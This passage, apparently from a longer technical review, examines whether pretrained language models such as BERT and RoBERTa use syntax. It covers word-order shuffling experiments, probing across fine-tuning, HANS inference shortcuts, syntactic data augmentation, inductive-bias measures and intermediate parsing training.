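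Malkin and colleagues found the same redundancy when GPT-2 had to predict the next word without knowing the order of the previous seven. Treating every order as equally likely reduced its accuracy from 38.1% to 14.3%. Weighting each order by its probability under GPT-2 brought accuracy back up to 36.3%. In 83% of cases, the true order was the most probable of the 5,040 possible orders.

### When the likely order is wrong

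A probable sentence can still have the wrong meaning. One original sentence in the reconstruction experiment described an essay by Mao Zedong that furthered a thesis of Marx and Lenin. In the reconstruction, Marx and Lenin wrote the essay and the thesis was Mao's.

Three people compared 250 reconstructed Wikipedia sentences with the originals. Only 47 were identical. Among sentences of fewer than 20 words, the raters judged more than half to have a similar or identical meaning, but the share fell sharply for longer sentences. This drop fits poorly with the researchers' claim that a sentence's words can rarely be rearranged to give substantially different information. But some reconstructions may have been rated low because they were unreadable, which reflects the limits of the search more than the ambiguity of the words.

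Chen, O'Donnell and Reddy (2024), in *When does word order matter and when doesn't it?*, tested whether such ambiguity explains which labels survive shuffling. They trained a T5 model to put scrambled Wikipedia sentences back in order. It restored the original order 94.8% of the time on new sentences like "Sam throws the rock", but 50.6% of the time on sentences like "Sam beats John", as expected if it could only guess which name came first.

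For each sentence *s* and scrambled version *t*, they then calculated

pmi(*s*; *t*) = log₂ [*q*(*s* | *t*) / *p*(*s*)],

where *q*(*s* | *t*) is the probability that the reordering model gives the original sentence, and *p*(*s*) is the probability of that sentence under an ordinary language model. If a sentence has a probability of 1/1,024 and its words allow only one order, the result is 10 bits. If they allow two equally likely orders, it is 9 bits, and the missing bit is what the word order would have added.

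Across seven tasks, RoBERTa was more likely to keep a correct label after shuffling when this number was high. The relationship was almost flat for SST-2 and MRPC but steep for BoolQ, which asks yes-or-no questions about a passage, and COPA, where the model picks which of two statements best fits a premise. On RTE, RoBERTa kept its labels at a rate close to chance when the number was low.

This supports the redundancy explanation, with some uncertainty, because the 95% interval for the overall effect (−0.09 to 3.67) just includes zero. The measure is also imperfect, because a sentence with rare words has a low *p*(*s*) and can score highly even if its order is ambiguous. Chen and colleagues adjusted for sentence length but not for rare words.

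Their result also leaves open whether RoBERTa ignores the order of a shuffled sentence or first restores it, because in both cases labels would survive shuffling more often when the original order can be recovered. Malkin and colleagues attribute the models' ability to infer word order to "understanding of syntax" and knowledge of the world. Their experiment shows that the words contain most of the information GLUE requires, but it does not show that BERT ignores syntax.

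BERT doesn't seem to restore word order very well by itself, though. If it did, random order would have lowered its scores only slightly and GPT-2's reconstruction would have added almost nothing, but the reconstruction added 14 points on MNLI. The results from Feldman and colleagues on hidden words also suggest this. After they scrambled the whole sentence, the correct word was among the top five predictions in at most 5.3% of cases for mBERT and 6.7% for XLM-R. The scrambling also moved the gap, so this doesn't measure restoration directly.

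Feldman and colleagues also replaced every word with its dictionary form. In normal word order, this reduced mBERT's accuracy in Russian from 27.6% to 11.9%, which suggests that the model uses word endings, although it also had to predict the dictionary form of the hidden word. Yet accuracy still collapsed when the words were scrambled with their endings intact. Word endings could in principle reveal a sentence's structure, but they may be of little help to a model that has learned to use them only in normal word order.

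A model given shuffled words might still restore short phrases, or infer a plausible event without restoring any order. *How Order-Sensitive Are LLMs?* found that newer language models often recover the meaning of a scrambled subject and predicate but fail to put the characters in their exact original order. If the words are "doctor", "actor" and "paid", a model using either method could only guess who paid. A model that reliably identifies who paid in the intact sentence must therefore be using information that shuffling removed.

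## What fine-tuning does with the syntax a model already has

Before fine-tuning, BERT already distinguishes who did what to whom in at least some of its layers. For inference tasks, most of the evidence suggests that fine-tuning leaves this information in place instead of overwriting it, and that the classifier learns to rely on something else.

### Probing before and after fine-tuning

Mosbach, Khokhlova and colleagues (2020), in *On the Interplay Between Fine-tuning and Sentence-level Probing for Linguistic Knowledge*, trained linear probes on the base versions of BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT before and after fine-tuning. They fine-tuned the models on CoLA, SST-2, RTE and SQuAD; in SQuAD, a model finds the answer to a question in a paragraph. The most syntactic of their three probes had to detect whether two neighbouring words in a sentence had been swapped. Its input was either the vector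 of the classification marker or the average of all the vectors in the sentence. The table shows the change in its accuracy, in percentage points, for layers 7 to 12.

| Fine-tuning task | BERT, marker | BERT, average | RoBERTa, marker | RoBERTa, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA | +4.7 | +1.5 | +5.4 | +1.7 |
| RTE | −0.4 | −0.3 | +0.4 | −1.3 |
| SQuAD | −1.5 | −1.7 | −4.3 | −3.1 |
| SST-2 | −4.6 | −3.2 | −7.2 | −4.9 |

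In the lower half of the networks, no change exceeded 2.4 points.

Fine-tuning on CoLA, the grammaticality task, mainly improved the marker's vector. That vector still did not do significantly better than the average of the vectors had before fine-tuning, so the model may have learned little new about word order. Instead, fine-tuning seems to have moved existing information into the one vector that the classifier receives. In RoBERTa, the marker's attention spread over more words in the last three layers, which fits this explanation.

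The losses after SST-2, the film-review task, are harder to interpret. Mosbach and colleagues leave open whether fine-tuning removed the information or only made it unreadable by a linear probe. They found that fine-tuning made BERT and RoBERTa worse at predicting hidden words, more so after SST-2 than after CoLA. Most of that decline came from the last layers.

Detecting swapped neighbouring words requires less syntax than recovering a syntax tree. *On the Evolution of Syntactic Information Encoded by BERT's Contextualized Representations* (Pérez-Mayos, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) therefore used Hewitt and Manning's structural probe, trained on layer 7 of BERT-base at 30 points during fine-tuning, for six tasks with five runs each.

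Fine-tuning on parsing raised the share of links the probe recovered, but fine-tuning on part-of-speech tagging lowered it throughout, even as tagging accuracy rose to 97%. The share also fell slightly and steadily for paraphrase identification, a little more steeply for question answering, and by about 12 points almost immediately for semantic role labelling, in which the model identifies who did what to whom. For these last three tasks, however, the correlation between predicted and true tree distances stayed roughly stable.

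Pérez-Mayos and colleagues conclude that the tasks concerned with meaning mostly preserve syntax, which they take as a sign that syntax is important for those tasks. But fine-tuning on the task that seems to need syntax most caused a 12-point loss, which is hard to describe as preservation. Preserving syntax also doesn't show that a model uses it, since Ravichander and colleagues found that models retain properties that can't help them. Still, the loss was far from complete. If BERT started near the 79.8% that Hewitt and Manning measured at this layer, about 68% of links remained recoverable, compared with 48.9% from joining each word to its neighbour.

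Neither study fine-tuned a model on MNLI, where the most-discussed failures occur. Fine-tuning on RTE, another inference task, left BERT's scores almost unchanged, but RTE's 2,500 training pairs give a model little opportunity to lose what it learned in pretraining. McCoy and colleagues think fine-tuning on MNLI is also unlikely to substantially change what BERT can represent, because MNLI's training set is much smaller than BERT's pretraining corpus.

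### Three shortcuts for inference

HANS, McCoy and colleagues' test set, targets three shortcuts that a model could learn from MNLI. A model using any of these shortcuts predicts that a premise entails certain sentences made from its own words. The last two columns show how accurately BERT-base, fine-tuned on MNLI, classifies pairs where the shortcut gives the right answer and pairs where it gives the wrong one.

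| Shortcut | What it treats as entailed | Example of an error | Shortcut right | Shortcut wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | Any sentence built from the premise's words | "The doctor was paid by the actor" entails "The doctor paid the actor" | 95% | 16% |
| Subsequence | Any unbroken run of words in the premise | "The doctor near the actor danced" entails "The actor danced" | 99% | 4% |
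| Constituent | Any complete subtree of the premise's syntax tree | "If the artist slept, the actor ran" entails "The artist slept" | 98% | 16% |

BERT reached 84% on MNLI's own test set. HANS merges "neutral" and "contradiction" into one label, so guessing would score 50%. Scores as low as 4% therefore mean that the model was systematically choosing "entailment". On the simplest pairs, in which the subject and object are swapped, BERT got none right.

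The researchers generated the pairs from templates, 1,000 of each of 30 types. They chose nouns and verbs that combine plausibly in either order, so a model could not reject a hypothesis just because it described an unlikely event. On a sample of the pairs, crowd workers averaged 76% accuracy and linguists averaged 97%. The crowd workers did about equally well on entailed and non-entailed pairs, so the shortcuts don't explain their errors.

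The examples for the three shortcuts do not test syntax equally well. Rejecting "The artist slept" in the last example depends on the meaning of "if", since replacing "if" with "because" would make the inference valid without changing the sentence's structure. The lexical overlap pairs are better evidence because the correct answer for many of them depends only on who did what to whom.

The model SPINN is a useful comparison because it combines words along a parse tree supplied with the input, so it did not have to discover syntax. After training on MNLI, it still scored only 2%, 6% and 11% on cases where the three shortcuts fail. Access to the right structure was evidently not enough to make it use that structure for inference.

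MNLI gives models little reason to do so. In its training set, 1,274 pairs support the subsequence shortcut and 72 contradict it, while 1,004 support the constituent shortcut and 58 contradict it. Of the 261 pairs that contradict the lexical overlap shortcut, 133 have a negation in the premise that the hypothesis lacks, as in "I don't care" paired with "I care". A model could handle these by learning that such a negation means contradiction, and keep the shortcut for everything else.

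### The same model fine-tuned 100 times

BERT's result on HANS also depends on chance. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned BERT-base on MNLI 100 times, varying only the classifier's random starting weights and the order of the training examples.

| Test | Lowest run | Average | Highest run |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 83.6% | about 84% | 84.8% |
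| HANS, all pairs where lexical overlap fails | 5% | 28% | 55% |
| Subject and object swapped | 0% | 19% | 66% |
| Prepositional phrases | 4% | 41% | 76% |
| Relative clauses | 9% | 33% | 67% |
| Conjunctions | 12% | 45% | 72% |
| Passives | 0% | 1% | 4% |

On MNLI, two runs gave the same label to 93.1% of sentence pairs on average. Ordinary test data therefore gave almost no indication of which runs would label "The lawyer visited the doctor" as not following from "The doctor visited the lawyer".

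All 100 runs started from the same pretrained weights, so the syntax BERT encoded before fine-tuning can't explain why one run got no swapped pairs right and another got 66% right. At least part of the failure on HANS must come from what happens during fine-tuning. But no run got more than 4% of the passives right, and a shared weakness in the pretrained model could explain that.

The variation also makes single results on HANS unreliable. The original 16% on lexical overlap came from one run, and the average over 100 runs was 12 points higher. Even the best runs were only modestly above chance, so none had fully learned the task.

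The researchers attribute the variation to the many solutions that fit MNLI equally well. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) cites a later analysis by Juneja and colleagues, who found that the better and worse runs lie in separate basins, which are regions of weight space with low training error, separated by regions of higher error. This suggests that the runs reached different kinds of solution rather than learning the same one to different degrees.

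### Missing syntax or a missing connection

In *Syntactic Data Augmentation Increases Robustness to Inference Heuristics*, Min, McCoy and colleagues (2020) tested two explanations for BERT's failures. According to the "representational inadequacy hypothesis", the pretrained model lacks some of the necessary syntax, so it should need many new examples of each construction and transfer little from one to another. According to the "missed connection hypothesis", it has the syntax but MNLI contains too few examples that show how syntax affects the label, so a few examples of one construction should also improve its performance on others.

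"Syntactic Data Augmentation Increases Robustness to Inference Heuristics" (Min et al., 2020) created new training pairs by swapping the subject and object of sentences from MNLI. For example, the premise "This small collection contains 16 El Grecos" was paired with the hypothesis "16 El Grecos contain this small collection" and labelled "neutral". The study added 101, 405 or 1,215 such pairs to the MNLI training set and fine-tuned BERT-base 15 times for each amount.

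Fine-tuning with three increasing amounts of added examples raised accuracy from 28% to 46%, 71% and 73% on HANS pairs where relying on lexical overlap gives the wrong answer. The middle amount was about 0.1% of the training set. Accuracy on MNLI stayed at 84%. Adding pairs with shuffled words and random labels did not help, so the improvement depended on the syntactic information in the new examples.

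With 405 or more added examples, accuracy on swapped subjects and objects rose from 19% to 100%. BERT may only have learned the new pattern, so results on the other constructions are more informative. But accuracy on non-entailed pairs would also rise if BERT just answered "entailment" less often. The next table therefore also includes accuracy on entailed pairs of the same broad type, and the average of the two. It compares BERT with no added examples to BERT with 1,215.

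| Construction | Not entailed | Entailed | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prepositional phrases | 41% → 89% | 100% → 86% | 70.5% → 87.5% |
| Relative clauses | 33% → 83% | 99% → 89% | 66.0% → 86.0% |
| Conjunctions | 45% → 81% | 83% → 66% | 64.0% → 73.5% |
| Passives | 1% → 13% | 100% → 67% | 50.5% → 40.0% |

The averages rose by 17 points for prepositional phrases and 20 for relative clauses, though BERT had seen no added examples of either construction. These gains are good evidence for a missed connection, since a general tendency to answer "entailment" less often can't explain them. The gain for conjunctions was smaller, and BERT ended up below chance on passives.

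Transfer to the other two shortcuts was also limited. Accuracy on non-entailed pairs rose from 5% to 23% for subsequences and from 13% to 18% for constituents. The large exception was pairs such as "The managers heard the secretary resigned" and "The managers heard the secretary", where accuracy rose from 2% to 50%.

Min and colleagues conclude that the new examples led BERT to use abstract syntactic representations it already had. A simpler rule could explain much of the same pattern. Suppose BERT learned to answer "entailment" only if the same noun follows the verb in both sentences. With this rule, BERT would correctly deny that "The actors called the banker who the tourists saw" entails "The banker called the tourists", because "banker" follows "called" in the first sentence and "tourists" follows it in the second. BERT would also get the typical non-entailed pairs with prepositional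 phrases and conjunctions right.

The same rule fails on passives. "The senators were helped by the managers" does not entail "The senators helped the managers", but "managers" follows "helped" in both. The rule also wrongly rejects many entailed passives and conjunctions, and BERT lost more accuracy on those than on entailed prepositional phrases and relative clauses. However, the rule can't explain the gain on "The managers heard the secretary", and BERT still got two thirds of entailed passives right. The experiment is therefore clearer evidence that BERT began to use word order for inference than that it began to use whole trees.

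Min and colleagues suspect that BERT's pretrained representations of passives are inadequate, and suggest that it may need many more examples to learn the construction. Adding 1,215 passive examples barely helped. Accuracy on non-entailed passives was 1%, lower than the 13% after adding examples with swapped subjects and objects.

An earlier experiment by McCoy and colleagues shows that BERT can learn to label them correctly. They added 30,000 HANS-like pairs, covering all 30 types, to the training set, after which BERT scored about 100% on every part of HANS. To test whether BERT had only memorised the templates, they also withheld some types from training. BERT scored 97% on withheld non-entailed pairs with prepositional phrases but 0% on withheld entailed passives. The training data still contained non-entailed passives, so BERT had probably learned a new shortcut, treating a passive premise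 as a sign of non-entailment.

These added pairs also helped somewhat beyond HANS. Another test set has pairs of sentences that share words and make comparisons such as "more nasty than". On its non-entailed pairs, accuracy rose from 28% to 73% for short sentences but only from 26% to 33% for long ones, perhaps because most HANS sentences are short.

### Choosing between a surface rule and a grammatical rule

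Inference requires knowledge of meaning and the world as well as syntax, which complicates the study of how a model chooses between rules. *Learning Which Features Matter* (Warstadt, Zhang et al., 2020) uses simpler tasks in which two rules, one grammatical and one superficial, fit the training data equally well. For example, the grammatical rule might be "the main verb ends in -ing" and the surface rule "the sentence contains 'the'".

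| Sentence | Main verb in -ing | Contains "the" | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| The cats who eat mice are purring | Yes | Yes | Training, label 1 |
| Cats who are eating mice purr | No | No | Training, label 0 |
| Cats who eat mice are purring | Yes | No | Test |
| The cats who are eating mice purr | No | Yes | Test |

All four sentences contain a verb in -ing, so a model has to identify the main verb to apply the grammatical rule. Both rules fit the training data perfectly but give opposite answers on the test sentences. Warstadt and colleagues scored each model by the correlation between its answers and those of the grammatical rule. A score of 1 means the model always followed the grammatical rule, and −1 means it always followed the surface rule.

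They paired each of four grammatical features with each of five surface features to make 20 tasks. They tested RoBERTa-base, which had seen roughly 30 billion words in pretraining, and 12 RoBERTa models of their own, pretrained on between 1 million and 1 billion words. They also fine-tuned every model on each feature alone to check that it could learn the feature. Most models learned the features almost perfectly, though those pretrained on fewer than 100 million words had trouble with two of the grammatical ones.

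When both rules fit the data, the models pretrained on 1 billion words or less mostly learned the surface rule. Only RoBERTa-base learned the grammatical rule with any regularity, and it still often learned the surface rule. RoBERTa-base usually relied on grammar even in tasks where the word "the" predicted the label perfectly. Which rule a model learned also depended on the surface feature. Even without counterexamples, most models did not rely on sentence length, but they had a strong bias toward relying on whether a sentence was in title case.

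The researchers then replaced up to 1% of the training data with examples that fit only the grammatical rule. Models pretrained on 1 billion words began to favour that rule when these examples made up between 0.1% and 0.3% of the data. Models pretrained on 10 million or 100 million words needed between 0.3% and 1%, and those pretrained on 1 million words never fully switched. In one task, RoBERTa-base needed only 10 such examples among 10,000.

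A model can therefore represent a grammatical feature without preferring it, and the preference seems to require far more pretraining. However, the models differed in more than the amount of text. RoBERTa-base learned from a wider range of sources, and the researchers chose a model size separately for each amount of text. The experiments also tested simple features in artificial sentences. Warstadt and colleagues note that RoBERTa-base still adopts surface rules in natural language inference, a task that involves much besides syntax.

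### Ease of extraction and the number of counterexamples

Lovering, Jha and colleagues proposed in *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models* (2021) that two quantities predict which rule a model adopts. One is how easily the model can extract each feature. The other is the share of training examples that contain the surface feature without the grammatical one. These examples are evidence against the surface rule.

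They measured ease of extraction by description length. Imagine sending someone the labels for a set of sentences in batches. After each batch, a classifier trains on the labels sent so far and predicts the next ones, and the better its predictions, the fewer bits the sender needs. A feature that the classifier learns quickly therefore has a short description length. For a surface feature *s* and a target feature *t*, the relative ease of extracting the target is

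MDL(*s*) / MDL(*t*),

which is above 1 when the target is easier.

They first trained a small recurrent network on sequences of ten numbers. The surface feature was whether the sequence contained a 2. When the target was whether it contained a 1, the description length was 0.36 thousand bits for the surface feature and 0.29 thousand for the target, a ratio of about 1.25. The network learned the correct rule without error even when only 0.1% of training examples contradicted the surface rule. When the target was whether the first and last numbers matched, its description length was 398 thousand bits and the ratio was about 0.001. The network still made errors even with a large share of counterexamples.

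They then fine-tuned language models to judge whether sentences were grammatical, using 20 pairs of features. In one pair, the target was whether the verb agreed with its subject, and the surface feature was whether the noun before the verb was singular. "The piano teachers of the lawyer wound the handyman" has both features. Changing "wound" to "wounds" leaves only the surface feature and makes the sentence ungrammatical.

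Lovering and colleagues found that, across the 20 pairs, the rank correlation between the ratio and the model's average test score was 0.79 for BERT, 0.83 for RoBERTa, 0.73 for GPT-2 and 0.57 for T5, but only 0.14 for a recurrent network with fixed word vectors. The pretrained models used the grammatical feature when it was easier to extract than the surface one, even if no training example required them to.

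This could explain why Warstadt's smaller models tended to use surface rules instead of grammatical features they could learn almost perfectly. The surface features may have been easier to learn, since near-perfect accuracy on a grammatical feature doesn't show how easy it was to learn. It also fits the HANS results. Whether two sentences share words is probably easier to extract than who did what to whom, and the 261 MNLI pairs that contradict lexical overlap are only 0.07% of the training set. The 405 examples that Min and colleagues added raised that share to about 0.17%. The comparison is rough, because the shortcut applies to few MNLI pairs, and about 11% of those contradict it.

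The measure also differs from an ordinary probe score because Lovering and colleagues let all the network's weights change while it learned each feature. They therefore measured how quickly the network could learn the feature, not just how well a probe could read it from fixed vectors. This makes it less surprising that the measure predicts what the network learns when two features compete. A high score from a probe on a frozen BERT might not predict that as well.

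Lovering and colleagues acknowledge that their correlations don't show that easier extraction causes a model to use a feature. To test this, an experimenter would have to make syntax easier to extract before fine-tuning and then see whether the model relied on it more. For the first step, they suggest an intermediate training task such as parsing.

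## Training models to parse before the task

Glavaš and Vulić had already run a version of the experiment that Lovering and colleagues suggest. They trained BERT and RoBERTa to produce dependency trees, then fine-tuned them on ordinary tasks and compared them with models fine-tuned without the parsing step. If models don't use syntax because it is hard to extract, this *intermediate parsing training* should help, especially on tests where the words two sentences share suggest the wrong answer. It made little difference on any of the English tests.

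### A parser on top of BERT

Glavaš and Vulić added as little as possible to the pretrained network. They averaged the final vectors of each word's pieces to get one vector per word, and stacked these vectors as the rows of a matrix *X*. A second matrix, *X*′, has one more row at the top, the vector of the classification marker, which stands for the root of the tree. The parser then computes

*Y* = *X W X*′ᵀ + *B*,

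where *W* and *B* are learned. The number in row *i* and column *j* of *Y* scores candidate *j* as the head of word *i*, and the parser picks the highest score in each row. For "The doctor paid the actor", *Y* has five rows and six columns. With invented numbers, the row for "doctor" might look like this:

| root | The | doctor | paid | the | actor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | −2.0 | −4.1 | 5.2 | −2.6 | 0.8 |

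The parser would attach "doctor" to "paid". The 768 × 768 weights in *W* let the score depend on the direction of the relation. Without them, the score would be the dot product of two word vectors, which is the same in both directions, so "doctor depends on paid" would score the same as "paid depends on doctor". The parser chooses the label using a similar product, with a separate matrix for each type of relation.

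Other parsers of this kind put extra layers between the pretrained network and the scores. Glavaš and Vulić left them out so that most of the learning would have to happen in BERT's own weights, which are reused for the next task. After training the model on an English treebank from Universal Dependencies, they replaced the parser with a classifier and fine-tuned as usual.

Because learning to parse might overwrite useful knowledge from pretraining, they also trained a variant with adapters, small networks inserted into each layer. The adapters have 3–8% as many weights as the original model. They updated only the adapters during parsing training, then updated all the weights during fine-tuning on the task.

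### Results on English tasks

The tasks were inference (MNLI, with HANS as a further test), paraphrase detection (PAWS) and choosing one of three answers to a question about a social situation (SIQA). The table shows how many heads each parser found and how accurate each model then was on the tasks.

| Test | BERT, no parsing training | BERT, all weights trained to parse | BERT, adapters trained to parse | RoBERTa, no parsing training | RoBERTa, all weights trained to parse | RoBERTa, adapters trained to parse |
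|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads found | – | 91.9% | 90.1% | – | 93.0% | 91.5% |
| MNLI | 84.1% | 84.4% | 84.1% | 88.4% | 87.7% | 87.9% |
| HANS | 53.3% | 56.7% | 53.3% | 67.4% | 64.5% | 66.3% |
| PAWS | 92.4% | 91.9% | 92.4% | 94.7% | 94.9% | 94.7% |
| SIQA | 60.7% | 58.8% | 58.3% | 67.2% | 66.5% | 67.3% |

The models had clearly learned to parse, and did so nearly as well as the best parsers of the time. The adapter variant did no better on the tasks, so forgetting doesn't explain the lack of improvement.

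BERT gained 3.4 points on HANS, the test where syntax should matter most, while RoBERTa lost 2.9. BERT's gain is the largest in the table. Glavaš and Vulić suggest that RoBERTa did not benefit because its longer pretraining had already taught it the same syntax, but chance could explain both changes. Over the 100 runs by McCoy and colleagues, BERT's accuracy on non-entailed lexical overlap pairs ranged from 5% to 55%. Those pairs are a sixth of HANS, so they alone can shift the overall score by eight points between models trained the same way.

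### More syntax or more text?

The larger gains came from a multilingual experiment. Glavaš and Vulić trained mBERT and XLM-R to parse German, French, Turkish or Chinese, fine-tuned them on a task in English, and tested them on the same task in the language they had learned to parse. Parsing was therefore their only training on that language after pretraining.

mBERT improved by up to 3.4 points on Chinese paraphrases (from PAWS-X, a translation of PAWS), and by 5.4 points in Turkish and 4.2 in Chinese on XCOPA, where the model picks the likelier cause or result of an event from two options. XLM-R, which had seen far more text in these languages, did not benefit. With all weights trained, it did worse on seven of nine tests.

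Training a model to parse also exposes it to more sentences in the target language, which might help even without parse trees. As a control, Glavaš and Vulić trained mBERT to predict hidden words in the same treebank sentences. They did this in four settings where training on parsing had helped, using adapters for PAWS-X and training all the weights for XCOPA. The last column is calculated from their accuracy figures.

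| Test | No extra training | Parsing | Hidden words | Share of the gain without trees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAWS-X, French | 86.3% | 87.1% | 86.8% | 63% |
| PAWS-X, Chinese | 76.4% | 78.7% | 78.6% | 96% |
| XCOPA, Turkish | 52.0% | 57.4% | 56.4% | 81% |
| XCOPA, Chinese | 61.2% | 65.4% | 63.2% | 48% |

Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from the extra text. The comparison is biased towards parsing, because the researchers chose these settings for their good parsing results, which were probably partly luck. Chinese XCOPA is the only setting with a gap of more than one point that the trees might explain. Glavaš and Vulić didn't report the same control for BERT's gain on HANS.

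### How parsing training changes the vectors

To see what the models had learned, Glavaš and Vulić compared their vectors before and after each kind of training. They ran treebank sentences through two versions of a model and averaged the vectors in each sentence at a given layer. Call the resulting matrices *X*₁ and *X*₂, with one row per sentence and each column shifted to average zero. The similarity of the two versions at that layer is

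‖*X*₂ᵀ*X*₁‖² / (‖*X*₁ᵀ*X*₁‖ ‖*X*₂ᵀ*X*₂‖),

where ‖ ‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The result is 1 if the second version has only rotated or rescaled the vectors, and lower if it has moved sentences relative to one another.

Layers 1 to 7 hardly changed, with most scores at 0.9 or above. Training on parsing changed BERT's higher layers about as much as fine-tuning on MNLI did, but the two versions of those layers differed from each other. Glavaš and Vulić concluded that parsing training teaches BERT something new, but not what it needs for inference. The multilingual models changed even more, but their task scores hardly improved. To explain this, Glavaš and Vulić proposed that the structure in treebanks differs substantially from the structure that helps with these tasks.

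This mismatch hypothesis rests on their assumption that a larger change in the vectors means more new knowledge, but a model can rearrange its vectors without learning anything new. Fine-tuning on CoLA, for example, seems mainly to have moved existing information into the classification marker. The structural probe finds trees most easily in BERT's middle layers, while this parser reads them from the last layer, so much of the training may have moved existing structure to that layer. Averaging the vectors in each sentence also hides which word's vector changed, and could miss a change in how the model represents who did what to whom.

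### What a lack of improvement implies

Rogers and colleagues took the result as a sign that BERT doesn't need its syntax for these tasks, although a model that already used its syntax would also gain little. The strength of the evidence can be put in terms of odds:

odds after the result = odds before × *P*(no gain | syntax unused) / *P*(no gain | syntax used).

Suppose a model that doesn't use syntax would fail to improve after learning to parse 95% of the time, since a treebank doesn't show how trees relate to a task's labels. Suppose a model that already uses syntax would fail to improve 90% of the time, since it has little left to learn. The likelihood ratio is then 1.06, so seeing no improvement would move someone who thought the two equally likely from 50% to 51% confidence that the model doesn't use syntax. These figures are invented, but the result is weak evidence whenever both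 probabilities are high.

Scores on two of the English tests probably failed to improve for different reasons. On PAWS, BERT reached 92.4% without parsing training. A model that only compared words could hardly score that high, so BERT must already use word order there, whether or not it uses trees. Parsing training therefore had little to add.

On HANS, by contrast, BERT was close to chance, so it had plenty of room to improve. It seems to have lacked a connection between syntax and the label. Min and colleagues fixed its errors on swapped subjects and objects with a few hundred labelled inference examples, which a treebank doesn't contain. After parsing training, a single matrix applied to BERT's last layer could find 91.9% of syntactic heads, but words shared between the two sentences remained an easy cue, and training on MNLI still rewarded the model for using it.

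In a final footnote, Glavaš and Vulić say they expect formal syntax to remain useful where text is scarce, but think that large models pretrained on plenty of text "can implicitly capture" its benefits. This explanation differs from the mismatch hypothesis. If pretraining makes trees redundant, trees should help models without pretraining but not pretrained ones. If treebanks contain the wrong kind of structure, a pretrained model should benefit from another kind. Other ways of adding structure provide some evidence on both predictions.

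### Does pretraining make trees redundant?

In *Shallow Syntax in Deep Water*, Swayamdipta, Peters and colleagues (2019) compared models with and without pretrained vectors, giving the model each word's chunk label as an extra input. Chunks are a simplified kind of syntax that divides a sentence into flat, labelled phrases, such as noun phrases. The pretrained vectors came from a version of ELMo that uses attention. This version predicts words from the left and from the right separately, so it is not a masked language model.

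| Task | Without ELMo | Chunks added | With ELMo | Chunks added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding names | 88.1 | 88.6 | 91.5 | 91.6 |
| Finding names, 18 categories | 78.5 | 78.9 | 85.7 | 85.9 |
| Phrase-structure parsing | 88.9 | 90.8 | 94.1 | 94.3 |
| Sentiment, five levels | 51.6 | 51.1 | 53.0 | 52.6 |

Sentiment is scored by accuracy and the other tasks by F1, which balances missed answers against false ones. For parsing, chunks added 1.9 points without ELMo but only 0.2 with it, as we would expect if pretraining had made them redundant. For sentiment, chunks didn't help either model, so the task probably doesn't require them. An experiment with only pretrained models would have shown no clear gain on either task, so it could not have distinguished whether pretraining had made chunks redundant or the task didn't require them.

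Swayamdipta and colleagues also added chunks during pretraining, letting the model use the chunks of the preceding words to predict the next word. The resulting model encoded more syntax: a probe recovered chunks with an F1 of 96.9, compared with 92.2 for ordinary ELMo. Yet scores on the four tasks barely changed.

Full trees can still help a pretrained model if they are accurate enough. In *Do Syntax Trees Help Pre-trained Transformers Extract Information?*, Sachan, Zhang and colleagues (2021) supplied a tree with every sentence during fine-tuning and testing. A small network passed information between words linked in the tree, either after BERT's last layer or inside its attention layers. The table shows F1 scores for BERT-base on semantic role labelling.

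| Source of the test trees | Correct heads | Trees added after BERT | Trees added inside BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| No trees | – | 87.5 | 87.5 |
| Human annotators | – | 90.1 | 91.0 |
| Parser trained on the same kind of text | 92.7% | 87.4 | 87.5 |
| General-purpose parser | 84.2% | 87.5 | 87.4 |

The human-annotated trees raised scores by 2.6 to 3.5 points, and by about two for RoBERTa-large. Fine-tuned BERT was therefore not fully using syntactic information that helps with the task. But even a parser that got almost 93% of the heads right didn't help. Sachan and colleagues conclude that parsers' trees are largely redundant with what BERT has already learned. Perhaps the same sentences are difficult for both, so the parser is least reliable where BERT would benefit most from a correct tree.

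Two things complicate the results. The phrases that the model has to label are constituents of the human-made trees, so those trees partly reveal where the answers begin and end. And the models tested with the more accurate parser had been fine-tuned on human trees, so they had learned to rely on the trees they were given, which were sometimes wrong at test time. The results also depended on the task. Human trees didn't help BERT find names. Parsers' trees added only 0.3 points on extracting relations between people or organisations, and lowered the score by 4.5 points when they were added inside BERT.

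### Learning from a grammar-based model

A third approach changes pretraining. In *Syntactic Structure Distillation Pretraining for Bidirectional Encoders*, Kuncoro, Kong and colleagues (2020) trained BERT-base to imitate a teacher model that builds a phrase-structure tree as it generates a sentence. The teacher is slow, so they trained it on only 3.6 million automatically parsed sentences, about 3% of BERT's training data. BERT then learned to predict both the hidden word and the probabilities the teacher gave to all possible words, with equal weight on each.

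The teacher works in one direction, while BERT receives the words on both sides of a gap. In "The dogs by the window ___ the cat", a teacher working from the left would favour plural verbs, including "bark", which doesn't fit before "the cat". Kuncoro and colleagues therefore trained a second teacher to work from the right, and scored each word *w* by

*t*(*w* | left) × *r*(*w* | right) / *q*(*w*),

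rescaled so that the scores add up to 1. Here *t* and *r* are the two teachers' probabilities and *q* is the word's overall frequency, which would otherwise count twice. "Chase" fits both sides and gets a high score.

| Test | Ordinary BERT | BERT with the teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Phrase-structure parsing (F1) | 95.35 | 95.70 |
| Semantic role labelling (F1) | 86.08 | 86.39 |
| Coreference (F1) | 72.71 | 73.69 |
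| CoLA (correlation × 100) | 53.1 | 55.3 |
| Seven other GLUE tasks (average) | 84.2 | 83.5 |

The gains seem to come from the teacher's grammar. When BERT instead imitated a recurrent network that was trained on the same sentences but had no built-in trees, it mostly did slightly worse, and its validation score on coreference fell from 72.5 to 69.3. This kind of structure therefore added something that ordinary pretraining had not fully provided.

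The gains were on tasks that require a structured answer and on CoLA, which tests grammar directly. Kuncoro and colleagues think the other GLUE tasks depend more on word meanings, and that the teacher's small training set slightly weakened BERT's knowledge of word meanings. If so, the lower average on those tasks comes partly from this loss and partly from how little they require syntax. Syntax helped more when labelled data was scarce. On semantic role labelling, the teacher removed 3.5% of the errors with 5% of the examples, and 2.2% with all of them.

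### Semantic graphs instead of syntax trees

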